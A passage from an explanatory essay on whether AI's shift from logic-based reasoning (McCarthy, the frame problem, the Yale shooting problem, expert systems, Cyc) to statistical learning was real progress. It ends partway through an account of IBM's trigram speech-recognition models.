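# From Symbolic Logic to Statistical Learning: Was It Real Progress on Machine Intelligence?

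## What is being compared, and what would count as progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, holding conversations or planning a journey. Researchers have taken two main approaches. Some express human knowledge as symbols and rules, and have the machine reason from them. Others give the machine examples and a procedure for adjusting itself until its answers fit the examples. Rule-writing dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. From the 1990s researchers moved to learning from data, which led to the large language models behind today's chatbots. People disagree about whether this change brought machines closer to intelligence or only made them better at prediction.

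In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, the logician Avigad (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, on the contrast between the two approaches. In their account, the logic-inspired approach treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and its practitioners design by hand both the symbols that represent knowledge and the rules of inference that operate on them. The brain-inspired approach treats "learning representations from data" as the essence, and its practitioners design by hand the rule by which a network of simulated neurons changes its own connections.

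*Logic-based AI* is the approach of giving a machine knowledge as sentences in a formal language and having it act on what it deduces from them, as in the "advice taker" that John McCarthy proposed in the late 1950s. It is one kind of *symbolic AI*, which covers hand-written rules, symbols and search more broadly. *Statistical learning* means fitting a model to data so that it predicts well on new data. Neural networks are one kind of statistical learning, alongside many others that don't resemble the brain.

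### One task, done both ways

Take the job of recognising spam. A programmer who works with rules reads a few hundred unwanted messages, notices what they have in common and writes it down. One rule might be that a message is spam if it mentions a lottery and comes from a sender who is not in the recipient's address book. In logical notation:

∀m [ Mentions(m, lottery) ∧ ¬Known(sender(m)) → Spam(m) ]

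The program checks the two conditions and draws the conclusion. If it blocks a message by mistake, anyone can trace the decision to the sentence that caused it. The programmer adds an exception when a cousin writes from a new address about the office lottery pool, and another rule when spammers start spelling the word with a zero. All the knowledge in the filter comes from people who noticed something and found a way to state it.

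A programmer who works with data collects, say, 10,000 messages that people have already marked as spam or harmless, and chooses a general form for the answer. A simple choice is a weighted sum. For each word in a vocabulary of d words, let x be 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not, and compute

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A message with a score above zero counts as spam. The computer, not the programmer, sets the weights. It goes through the labelled messages repeatedly, and whenever it misclassifies one, it slightly raises or lowers the weights of the words in that message. "Lottery" might end with a weight of 2.1 and "meeting" with −1.4. If b is −1, a message that contains both words and no others with any weight scores −0.3 and gets through. Nobody decided that this message should get through, but people did choose the vocabulary, the form of the score, the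 examples and the labels, so a good deal of human judgement remains in the filter, in different places.

In the field's standard terms, the formula with its numbers filled in is a *model*, and the procedure that fills them in is *training*. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that training can produce, here every rule that results from putting numbers into the formula. This set is infinite but leaves out some very simple rules. Suppose a message is spam when it contains exactly one of two words, and harmless when it contains both or neither. The two spam cases require b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ > 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. The two harmless cases require b ≤ 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no weights can produce the rule. More data would not help, because the right rule is not in the class.

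The *training error* is the share of the training messages that the model gets wrong. The *true error* is the probability that it gets a new message from the same source wrong. Researchers can count the training error but can only estimate the true error, usually by testing the model on labelled messages kept out of training. The two can differ greatly. A program that stores all 10,000 messages with their labels, and calls everything else harmless, has a training error of zero. If half of all new mail is spam and none of it repeats a stored message word for word, its true error is 50%, no better than random guessing. *Statistical learning theory* is the mathematics of when a low training error carries over to unseen cases, and many of its results are *generalisation bounds*, which are proved upper limits on the true error.

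Hand-written rules also have a true error. The rule about lotteries fitted the few hundred messages the programmer happened to read, but its accuracy on next month's mail is just as uncertain as a learned rule's.

A *neural network* replaces the single weighted sum with many, arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its inputs with its own weights and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets all the weights together. Even a small network can represent the rule about exactly one of two words, so the hypothesis class has grown. A *large language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

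Larger models are harder to interpret. In the spam classifier, one can look up the weight of "lottery" and see what the word contributes. In a large network, as Avigad puts it, concepts lie "distributed opaquely across billions of parameters". This opacity seems to be a feature of large models rather than of learning from data in general, although people often attribute it to the latter. The small classifier also learned from data, and it is about as readable as the rules.

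### A theory, a practice and a set of systems

"The statistical turn" can mean a body of theorems, a way of doing engineering, or the machines that came out of it, and people arguing about it often switch between these meanings without saying so. In the case of the spam filter, a theorem about weighted-sum classifiers is true even if nobody ever builds one. In practice, an engineer collects labelled mail, trains a model, tests it on messages held back from training, and starts again when it gets worse. This can work even where the theorem does not apply. For example, spammers change their wording in response to the filter, so next month's messages no longer come from the same source as the training messages, and a guarantee that assumes the same source no longer holds. The engineer retrains the filter every week, and it continues to work tolerably well.

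A system is different again, because it can combine learned and hand-written parts. A company's mail filter probably contains a trained classifier, but also a manually entered list of blocked senders and an exception for the address book. If the filter works well, part of the credit belongs to the hand-written rules. Avigad describes a more impressive example, AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its designers ran a learning algorithm on top of Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. The result was a success for the whole system, and anyone who credited statistical learning alone would have to explain Lean's role.

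So a judgment about the theory, the practice or the systems does not settle the other two. A chatbot's success at writing code does not confirm the theorems, which may not be useful for a network of its size, and failure at a puzzle would not refute them. The same is true of logic-based AI. Logicians had established the main powers and limits of formal proof by the early 1940s, and those results remain true even though expert systems (programs built from the rules of human specialists) later sold badly.

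### What the founders were after

The field's founders said fairly clearly what they wanted, but they wanted two things, which makes it harder to check whether the field has delivered.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The game tests only performance, and Turing even wanted the definition of "machine" to include one whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how it works because they built it largely by experiment.

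Turing also saw a practical reason to prefer teaching a machine to programming it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write what the game required, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (That is roughly a billion digits, which matches his estimate of the storage.) He proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil.

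Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, although his proposal sounds like a forecast of statistical learning and is often read as one. One option was to build in a complete system of logical inference, which would put logic-based AI inside a learning machine. In his example, the machine holds two propositions, that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It combines them into an instruction and gets on with the homework. Turing wrote that he did not know whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or with good sense organs and lessons in English, and that people should try both.

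The field got its name five years later, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based it on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Their seven topics included both reasoning by rules and neural networks. Under language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, which is close to what logic-based AI became. The next topic, "Neuron Nets", was how a set of hypothetical neurons might form concepts, a problem they said needed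 more theoretical work. Under a later topic, they proposed machine methods for forming abstractions from sensory data.

In the Dartmouth conjecture, a precise description of intelligence leads to a working machine. Turing thought the machine could come first. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, he compared programming a machine to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. He still wanted an explanation of thought, and ended the talk by saying he believed that trying to make a thinking machine would "help us greatly in finding out how we think ourselves".

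A modern neural network fits Turing's seed fairly well. Whether it fits the Dartmouth conjecture is harder to say. Its engineers can describe the training procedure exactly, often in a page of mathematics, and the Dartmouth proposal did name learning as one of the things to describe. They can also print out every weight, but they mostly cannot describe, in terms a person can follow, how the finished network does what it does. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn may regard the page of mathematics as a good part of the description the conjecture calls for, while someone who thinks it lies in reasoning will say that description is still missing.

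### Four yardsticks

Philosophers of science have long argued over what counts as progress when one way of doing research displaces another, but their accounts need some adjustment to apply to AI. *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén's survey of the debate, limits progress to improvements in theories and other representations of the world, whereas AI also produces tools, such as spam filters, that are hardly theories. The debate is still relevant to AI because the field's founders wanted an account of thought as well as a working machine, and deciding what counts as progress in machines raises some of the same difficulties. This suggests four measures of progress: the range of tasks that machines can do, their ability to master new tasks, the explanation of how intelligence works, and the solution of problems that the field had set itself.

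**Range of tasks.** The range of tasks machines can do is the obvious measure of progress, but Thomas Kuhn's work shows that it can miss what a field loses. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that research normally goes on within a *paradigm*, a shared body of theory, method and model solutions, and that in a revolution one paradigm replaces another. He measured progress by the number and importance of the puzzles solved. He also held that a later period may lack an explanation for something that an earlier one had successfully explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems but may lose some of its qualitative, explanatory power. A measure of progress in AI should therefore subtract what the field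 lost from what it gained. If a new filter makes half as many mistakes as the old one but can no longer give a reason for blocking a message, the missing explanation is arguably a small Kuhn-loss.

Counting is also difficult because adherents of rival paradigms may disagree about which problems need solving and what would count as a solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains that, in Kuhn's view, such disagreement makes a point-by-point comparison impossible, and each side argues for its paradigm in that paradigm's own terms. Something like this happens whenever one researcher cites error rates and another replies that lowering them was never the goal. This is the main reason to use several measures of progress and not combine them into a single score.

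**New tasks.** Imre Lakatos, who thought that Kuhn had made scientific change look irrational, compared whole research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that its adherents adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme has unexplained failures, so Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, distinguished good programmes from bad ones by their novel predictions. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate a comet's return from a brief stretch of its path, and the comet came back about seventy-two years later. A degenerating programme only adds hypotheses to fit facts that people already know.

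The programmer who adds a spam rule after each new trick is doing something uncomfortably like that. The distinction between training error and true error also resembles Lakatos's, since fitting known cases is much easier than succeeding on unseen ones. But the resemblance is limited, because new messages from the same source are hardly facts that nobody had dreamt of, and an engineer who has to retrain a classifier every week is also adjusting to facts after they appear. A closer analogue of Halley's comet is a machine that masters a kind of task its builders did not prepare it for. The AI researcher François Chollet later based a measure of intelligence on this ability.

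Critics of Lakatos complain that he needed a measure of a theory's empirical content and never supplied one. This yardstick has the same problem, because it requires knowing how new a task is, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on a large part of all published text. Lakatos also asked for patience with new research programmes, since they may take decades to start making progress. Neural networks were on the Dartmouth list in 1955, yet a strict judge would have dismissed them in 1975. It might be the same mistake to dismiss logic today.

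**Explanation.** Bird (2007) argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge, which requires beliefs that are both true and justified. His main example, as Dellsén reports it, is the French physicist René Blondlot, who believed in "N-rays" on the strength of unreliable observations. Bird argues that even if N-rays had turned out by luck to exist, Blondlot's "discovery" would not have been progress. By this standard, a machine that works adds to science only to the extent that people learn something from it. They always learn a little, such as the error rate a certain method reaches, but they may not learn anything about intelligence.

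Dellsén thinks science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before, rather than when they gain knowledge. Scientists who established that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city would gain knowledge but understand nothing new. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion looks like progress without knowledge, because it used a kinetic theory of heat that still lacked good support. Since Dellsén's definition accepts prediction without explanation, statistical learning may count as progress even when nobody can interpret the model. But it is unclear whether the people who run such a model have grasped how to predict or merely have a tool that does.

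The philosopher Larry Laudan defined progress as an increase in problem-solving effectiveness, measured by the number and importance of the problems solved, set against those left unsolved. He counted conceptual problems, such as an inconsistency inside a theory, as well as empirical ones. Logic-based AI left problems of both kinds, including the well-known frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. It is fair to ask whether any successor has solved them.

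But Laudan let each research tradition decide what its problems are, and did not require that solutions be true. Bird objected that a theory could then solve a problem about something that doesn't happen. His example was the medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. Dellsén points out that, on Laudan's account, a tradition can also make progress by declaring an unsolved problem to be a pseudo-problem. This danger is more relevant to AI. Researchers who work with neural networks may say that the frame problem was only ever a problem for people who insisted on writing everything down in logic. They may be right, but they would need an argument to show it, since losing interest in the problem doesn't.

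### Chess, for example

Turing mentioned in 1950 that many people thought chess was the best place to start. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, which Avigad counts as a landmark for symbolic AI. This solved a problem the field had set itself decades earlier, and by that measure it was a triumph. But it added very little to the range of tasks machines could do. Deep Blue could not take up a new game, and would have needed different programming to play draughts. Its engineers could explain how it worked, because they had written the criteria it used to judge positions, but it won by searching vastly more positions than any person considers.

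DeepMind's AlphaZero, which later surpassed Deep Blue, started from the rules of chess and trained a neural network by playing against itself. The same method also produced players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so AlphaZero does better on range and much better on new tasks, although each game needed its own training from scratch. It added less to the list of solved problems, because Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov, the world champion. On explanation it arguably went backwards, because Deep Blue's engineers could point to a criterion that someone had written, while AlphaZero's judgement of a position is stored in the weights of a network. AlphaZero is also not a pure case of learning, since it too searches ahead through possible moves. Someone who cares most about new tasks will call the step from Deep Blue to AlphaZero a large one, but neither machine plays much like Kasparov, which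 will matter to anyone who shared Turing's hope of finding out how we think.

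## Why did logic-based AI stall?

Logic-based AI began with the advice taker, a proposed but unwritten program described in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959). McCarthy wanted the program to have common sense, meaning that it would deduce for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what people told it and what it already had in memory. His worked example was a trip to the airport.

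### Getting to the airport

The traveller sits at a desk at home, has a car there too, and wants to be at the airport, which is in the same county. In McCarthy's notation:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

walkable(home), drivable(county), want(at(I, airport))

Another premise makes "at" carry over, so that a desk at home in the county is also in the county. Two rules cover travel:

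Walking: if x is walkable, y is at x, z is at x, and the traveller is at y, then the traveller can walk from y to z.

Driving: if x is drivable, y is at x, z is at x, the car is at y, and the traveller is at the car, then the traveller can drive from y to z.

With home for x, desk for y and car for z, all four conditions of the walking rule hold, so the traveller can walk from the desk to the car. Under another rule, anyone who has gone to a place is then at that place, so the walk would put the traveller at the car, which was the one condition missing from the driving rule. With county for x, home for y and airport for z in the driving rule, the traveller can then drive to the airport. The remaining premises chain achievable steps into a plan and turn the first step into an instruction. The deduction ends with do(go(desk, car, walking)), the instruction to walk from the desk to the car.

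McCarthy chose the argument's 17 premises himself, and the plan is trivial to anyone who sees them side by side. He left open how a program would find those 17 in a memory that also held unrelated facts, such as the price of stamps and the boiling point of water. Deduction doesn't help with this, because it only determines whether a conclusion follows from the premises, and endless useless conclusions do. Nearly thirty years later, in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy reported that programs built on general deduction still commonly produced many useless conclusions before they reached the one that mattered.

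McCarthy wanted programs that learn from experience, but he held that a program can learn only what someone could tell it. If a machine has no way to represent a lesson, it can't learn that lesson from any amount of experience. The weighted-sum spam filter partly supports him, since it could never learn the rule about exactly one of two words. But a machine can represent things that no person can put into a sentence, and the weights of a neural network contain many of them. McCarthy's argument therefore supports using a rich enough hypothesis class, but it doesn't obviously support starting with sentences.

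His better reason for using sentences was that one fact can be used for many purposes. Someone can tell a program that the car is at home without knowing how the program works or what it will do with the information. To him, changing a program's behaviour by rewriting its code was "education by brain surgery".

### Everything that stays the same

The 1959 notation could not represent time. Once the traveller reaches the car, the list gains at(I, car) but still contains at(I, desk). In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published the *situation calculus*, in which each changeable fact holds in a particular situation and each action leads from one situation to another. This made it possible to represent change over time but exposed a new difficulty, which they named the *frame problem*.

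Suppose someone paints a chair blue and then moves it to the garden. A program is given two rules about these actions: painting a thing a colour makes it that colour, and moving a thing to a place puts it there. A person would conclude that the chair is now blue and in the garden. The program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the obvious solution is to add *frame axioms*, which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving a thing does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position.

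With 100 actions and 500 properties, there are 50,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 pairs need a statement that the property changes, and the other 49,500 need a statement that it stays the same. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the general number of statements of the second kind at about twice the number of actions times the number of properties, which allows separate statements for a property that stays true and one that stays false. A person or a computer could write all these statements, but the program would still have to reason with them every time it acted.

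The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work at all. Turning the key starts the car unless the battery is dead, the tank is empty, or someone has stolen the engine. McCarthy's example was using a boat to cross a river. One can list a leak or missing oars in advance, but nobody would think to list a fence down the middle of the river, although anyone who saw one would change plans at once.

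Actions also have side effects, which a full set of axioms has to cover. For example, when a person walks into a room, their shirt moves with them. Researchers call this the *ramification problem*, and it complicates any simple rule that things stay as they are.

### Conclusions that a program can take back

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. In everyday reasoning, people may drop a conclusion when they learn more. Someone who hears that a colleague owns a car may decide to ask for a lift, then drop the idea on hearing that the car is at the repair shop.

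In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle published three logics that allowed for this, called *non-monotonic* logics. Reiter added default rules of the form "given A, conclude C unless something contradicts C". McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, considers only the possible situations in which as few abnormal things happen as possible, so the river has no fence unless there is a reason to think it has one. These logics were very attractive for the frame problem because a single default, that whatever held before an action still holds after it unless something contradicts this, could replace all 49,500 frame axioms.

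Then Steve Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, tried it on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. (Fred is a person in some versions and a turkey in others.) Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills Fred. Waiting has no listed effects. Does Fred die? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) works through the proof, which allows two outcomes:

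| | What everyone expects | What the logic also allows |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive, gun empty | Fred alive, gun empty |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun empty |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |

After the loading, the default fails once in each story. On the left Fred dies, and on the right the gun stops being loaded. The logic does not fix the order in which a program applies its defaults. If the program starts at the end, with "Fred stays alive through the shooting", it must conclude that the gun was empty, because a loaded gun would have killed him. It must then give up the default that the gun stayed loaded during the wait. A program that accepts only what holds in both stories therefore cannot conclude that Fred dies, so it cannot confirm that a good plan will work.

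Hayes later wrote that the puzzle had never impressed him because he did not see it as a problem. Shanahan (1998) answered that the story is trivial, but that any solution to the frame problem had better get it right, and that several early attempts did not.

### What the repairs settled

Researchers soon proposed repairs. Some gave earlier events priority over later ones. Vladimir Lifschitz and others added causes, so that a change without a cause counts against a story. This rules out the story in which the gun empties itself.

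Reiter's repair of 1991 did without defaults. For each property he wrote one *successor-state axiom*, which lists everything that can make the property true and everything that can make it false. For the gun it reads:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [ Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload ]

In words, the gun is loaded after action a in situation s if and only if either a was loading, or the gun was already loaded and a was not unloading. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The 500 properties need 500 such axioms instead of tens of thousands of frame axioms.

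Reiter called this a simple solution "(Sometimes)", and the qualification is necessary. Whoever writes the axiom must have thought of every action that can empty a gun, and the simple form assumes that actions have no side effects like those in the shirt-in-the-room example. Thielscher (1999) also points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor-state axioms represent what stays the same, but a program still has to infer it. To work out the full state after a ten-step plan, a program must carry 500 properties through ten steps. That takes 5,000 small inferences, nearly all of which show only that a property hasn't changed. Thielscher developed the fluent calculus to try to avoid this work.

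The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". That seems fair, and people who blame the frame problem for the failure of logic-based AI often overlook it. Philosophers had meanwhile applied the name to a harder problem, which is how a robot can find the facts that need attention without going through every fact it has. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard has to update the position of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not the room temperature. It could look only at the relevant facts, but relevance depends on the job. The robot needs to know that the cup can now be filled if it is making tea, and that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Axioms about cups don't settle which facts are relevant. This is much the same problem as how to find the 17 premises.

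### McDermott changes his mind

In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott attacked a view he called *logicism*. He had helped to invent non-monotonic logic, and Reichgelt (1987) counts him among the view's former adherents. Logicists start from the premise that an intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge, and they hold that people can and should write that knowledge down before they write the program. This requires a good share of the program's thinking to be deduction, because only then can one say what a set of sentences commits the program to without saying how it will use them.

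McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup can reasonably guess that somebody drank the soda, but can't deduce it, because the soda might have been spilled. Deciding whether a paper clip would do as a key ring takes knowledge of wire, holes and keys, and the hard part is combining that knowledge. McDermott considered six defences of logicism and found them all inadequate. One was to add a second layer of logic with sentences about how to use the first. He thought nothing general could be said about such a layer, and that if it could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

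The journal printed McDermott's paper with replies. Nils Nilsson defended the emphasis on written knowledge, saying that procedures matter but belong to computer science as a whole rather than to AI in particular. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) quoted this remark and found it more political than scientific, since it would put vision, memory and attention outside AI. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) thought McDermott too reasonable to be a mere defector, and held that the first question was what logicism is.

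Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott but thought he had despaired too soon. Doyle saw reasoning as something an agent does, so he thought it should be judged like other actions, by whether it is rational given what the agent wants. Two agents with the same beliefs can be "competent or comatose", depending on their motives. On this view, defaults are preferences for making certain assumptions. Doyle wanted to keep the logicists' practice of specifying things before building them and extend it to preferences and plans. The proposal is attractive, but he admitted that most of the formal concepts it needed did not yet exist.

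McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He granted that the soda-cup inference involves more than deduction but held that deduction is an essential part of it. Non-monotonic logic was less than ten years old, he noted, and his group had already found two ways to derive Fred's death. He wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a method that is "a lot better and isn't just logic in disguise". *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note among his files, adds a historical argument. A person who sees that a triangle has equal sides may judge by eye that its angles are equal, but after Euclid the same step is a deduction. On this view, the question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, regardless of how people make them, and each new area takes years of foundational work.

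That reply is good for triangles but weaker for soda cups. Deducing that somebody drank the soda raises the qualification problem again, because the program needs a premise that lists every way a cup can become empty, as well as grounds for ruling out every way except drinking.

Other critics thought McDermott had been too gentle. Hewitt (1986) argued in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* that the deeper problem was contradiction. Experts on a nuclear plant will hold some theories that imply the plant is safe and others that imply it isn't. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, "the plant is safe" implies "the plant is safe or the moon is made of cheese", and if we add "the plant is not safe", it follows that the moon is made of cheese. As Birnbaum put it, one bug that makes a knowledge base inconsistent leaves it as meaningless as gibberish.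 People, however, routinely hold contradictory beliefs and still manage everyday tasks such as getting to the airport.

### The price of knowledge

While the theorists argued, companies were selling programs that used logic much more modestly. An *expert system* applies a few hundred or a few thousand if-then rules in one narrow field. It is more an example of symbolic AI than of strictly logic-based AI, since its rules often work in only one direction and other programs can't use its facts. *Knowledge engineers* interviewed specialists, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialists about the mistakes. Bobrow and Stefik, who had built such systems, wrote in *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987) that much of the knowledge they needed was in no textbook because experts found it too obvious to write down. They discovered what was missing by watching the program do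 something stupid. This is evidence against the logicists' plan to write down the knowledge before writing the program.

The best-known success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into working configurations. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that XCON started with 480 rules, and that DEC credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Most companies couldn't afford that, and many found that software meant to replace scarce experts required them to hire new ones. The market collapsed, and the long slump that followed became known as the *AI winter*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. McDermott had described almost exactly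 this sequence as a worst case at a conference in 1984.

Doug Lenat thought expert systems contained too little knowledge outside their specialities. His project Cyc, which began in the early 1980s with the backing of an industrial consortium, aimed to write down everyday knowledge on the scale of an encyclopedia. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would be able to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. In the mid-1990s Cyc moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it, and its collection has since grown to 30 million rules. But Cyc never reached the point where it could learn the rest on its own. According to Communications of the ACM, this was partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to build.

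Cyc is the closest thing to an experiment on whether logic-based AI simply needed more facts. The result counts against that idea, but not decisively, because Lenat's estimate may have been too low and a defender can always argue that the system needs more rules. Still, Hewitt had predicted the difficulty with consistency, and it gets worse as the collection grows.

### Dreyfus and the things people can't write down

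The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that logic-based AI would not work. He distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. People use explicit facts and rules when they are beginners or when something goes wrong. They usually act without consulting rules when they recognise a face, steer through traffic or find the right thing to say at a funeral, and experts typically cannot state the rules when asked. Dreyfus thought this ability depends on having a body, a culture and things one cares about, and that it provides the background people need to make sense of facts.

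Dreyfus drew a general argument about rules from this. To use a fact, a program has to determine that the fact is relevant. That depends on the situation, so the program needs rules for telling which situation it is in. Those rules pick out certain features, such as the open cupboard and the waiting guest, but which features count depends on a wider situation, which needs rules of its own. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". He held that people escape it because, for them, the process ends in skill rather than in another rule.

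McDermott answered such worries by saying that people make mistakes too. They stop thinking before they have considered everything, and a program could do the same. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this only shifts the difficulty to specifying where the program should stop. The regress concerns written rules wherever they are stored, so a defender of logic could not escape it by pointing out that a machine need not store knowledge the way people do.

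Dreyfus's argument seems good against a program that gets all its common sense from sentences people have typed in, but it proves less than he wanted about machines in general. A system that learns skills from examples, without anyone stating the rules, is not obviously caught in the regress. Learned systems have since become much better at everyday common sense than anything built from axioms.

### What more money would have bought

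Some of the failures were due to a lack of money and data. Knowledge engineers were expensive, and nobody in 1985 had a large body of everyday facts in machine-readable form. Formalising common sense, as opposed to building expert systems, was always a small and poorly funded field, so it would be unfair to say that McCarthy's idea had every chance to succeed.

Faster computers would have been of limited help. Suppose a program can draw any of 20 inferences at each step. A ten-step proof is then one of about 10 trillion possible sequences (20¹⁰), and a computer a million times faster could search only four or five steps deeper in the same time. The program needs a way to judge which inferences are worth trying, and deduction does not supply one. This is a limit of principle, but it applies only to deduction by itself. Bobrow and Stefik concluded that logic is good for showing that a line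 of reasoning is sound but poor for finding one. Deduction by itself also cannot weigh a likely cause against an unlikely one, and by the end of the 1980s numerical probabilities had clearly worked better than non-monotonic logic in many applications.

Common sense is the area where it is hardest to tell whether logic-based AI faced a task that was impossible in principle or only impractical. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, three researchers axiomatised a benchmark problem about a cook who cracks an egg into a bowl. Each could prove that the normal procedure works, but none covered all the variations in the problem, such as a paper bowl, an upside-down bowl, or a coconut instead of an egg. Nobody has proved that common sense can't be formalised, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2024 version), the goal is so far off that guessing when it might be reached is hopeless,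 and human expertise might not be enough even with ample funding.

The programme did produce lasting results. It solved the technical frame problem and created non-monotonic logic, a branch of logic that logicians had not thought of on their own. Logic programming languages such as Prolog came out of the same work, and engineers have used its methods to plan robots' actions and reason about faults in machines. The programme also kept an advantage that Hewitt, a critic of logicism, listed among the strengths of deduction: anyone can check a proof from its text alone, at another time and place, without knowing how its author found it. Proof assistants such as Lean depend on this property.

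## Why did researchers turn to statistics?

The turn to statistics began well before the market for expert systems collapsed, in a group that did not think of its work as AI. In 1972 IBM started research on speech recognition, turning recorded speech into written words. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company worried computers would soon be powerful enough for everything its customers wanted, and that somebody suggested speech would use a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

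Most AI researchers at the time expected, with good reason, that speech recognition would require knowledge of the world. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* gives two sentences that teachers used to illustrate this, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". "Flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, but only someone who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies don't can tell which is which. If the researchers were right, speech recognition would not work until someone had written down common sense. From 1971, ARPA, as DARPA was then called, funded a rival project on "speech understanding", in which most teams relied on hand-written rules.

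### Choosing the likeliest sentence

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message garbled on its way to the listener. The speaker has a sequence of words W in mind, the computer receives only a sound A, and it should pick the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the computer can ignore it and choose the W with the largest P(A given W) × P(W). The *acoustic model* supplies P(A given W), the probability that those words would produce that sound. The *language model* supplies P(W), the probability that a speaker would say those words.

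To estimate P(W), the group first hoped for help from grammar. One of its linguists said he would "just make a little grammar", and never did. The group settled for *trigrams*, which means pretending that each word depends only on the two words before it. Suppose the training text contains "send the" 2,000 times, and "mail" comes next in 40 of them. The estimate for "mail" after "send the" is then 2%. But "send the nail" may never occur in the text, and with a probability of zero the computer could never recognise it, however clearly someone said it. So the group mixed in how often a word follows "the" and how often it occurs anywhere. With invented frequencies, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

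mail: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.01231

nail: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000031

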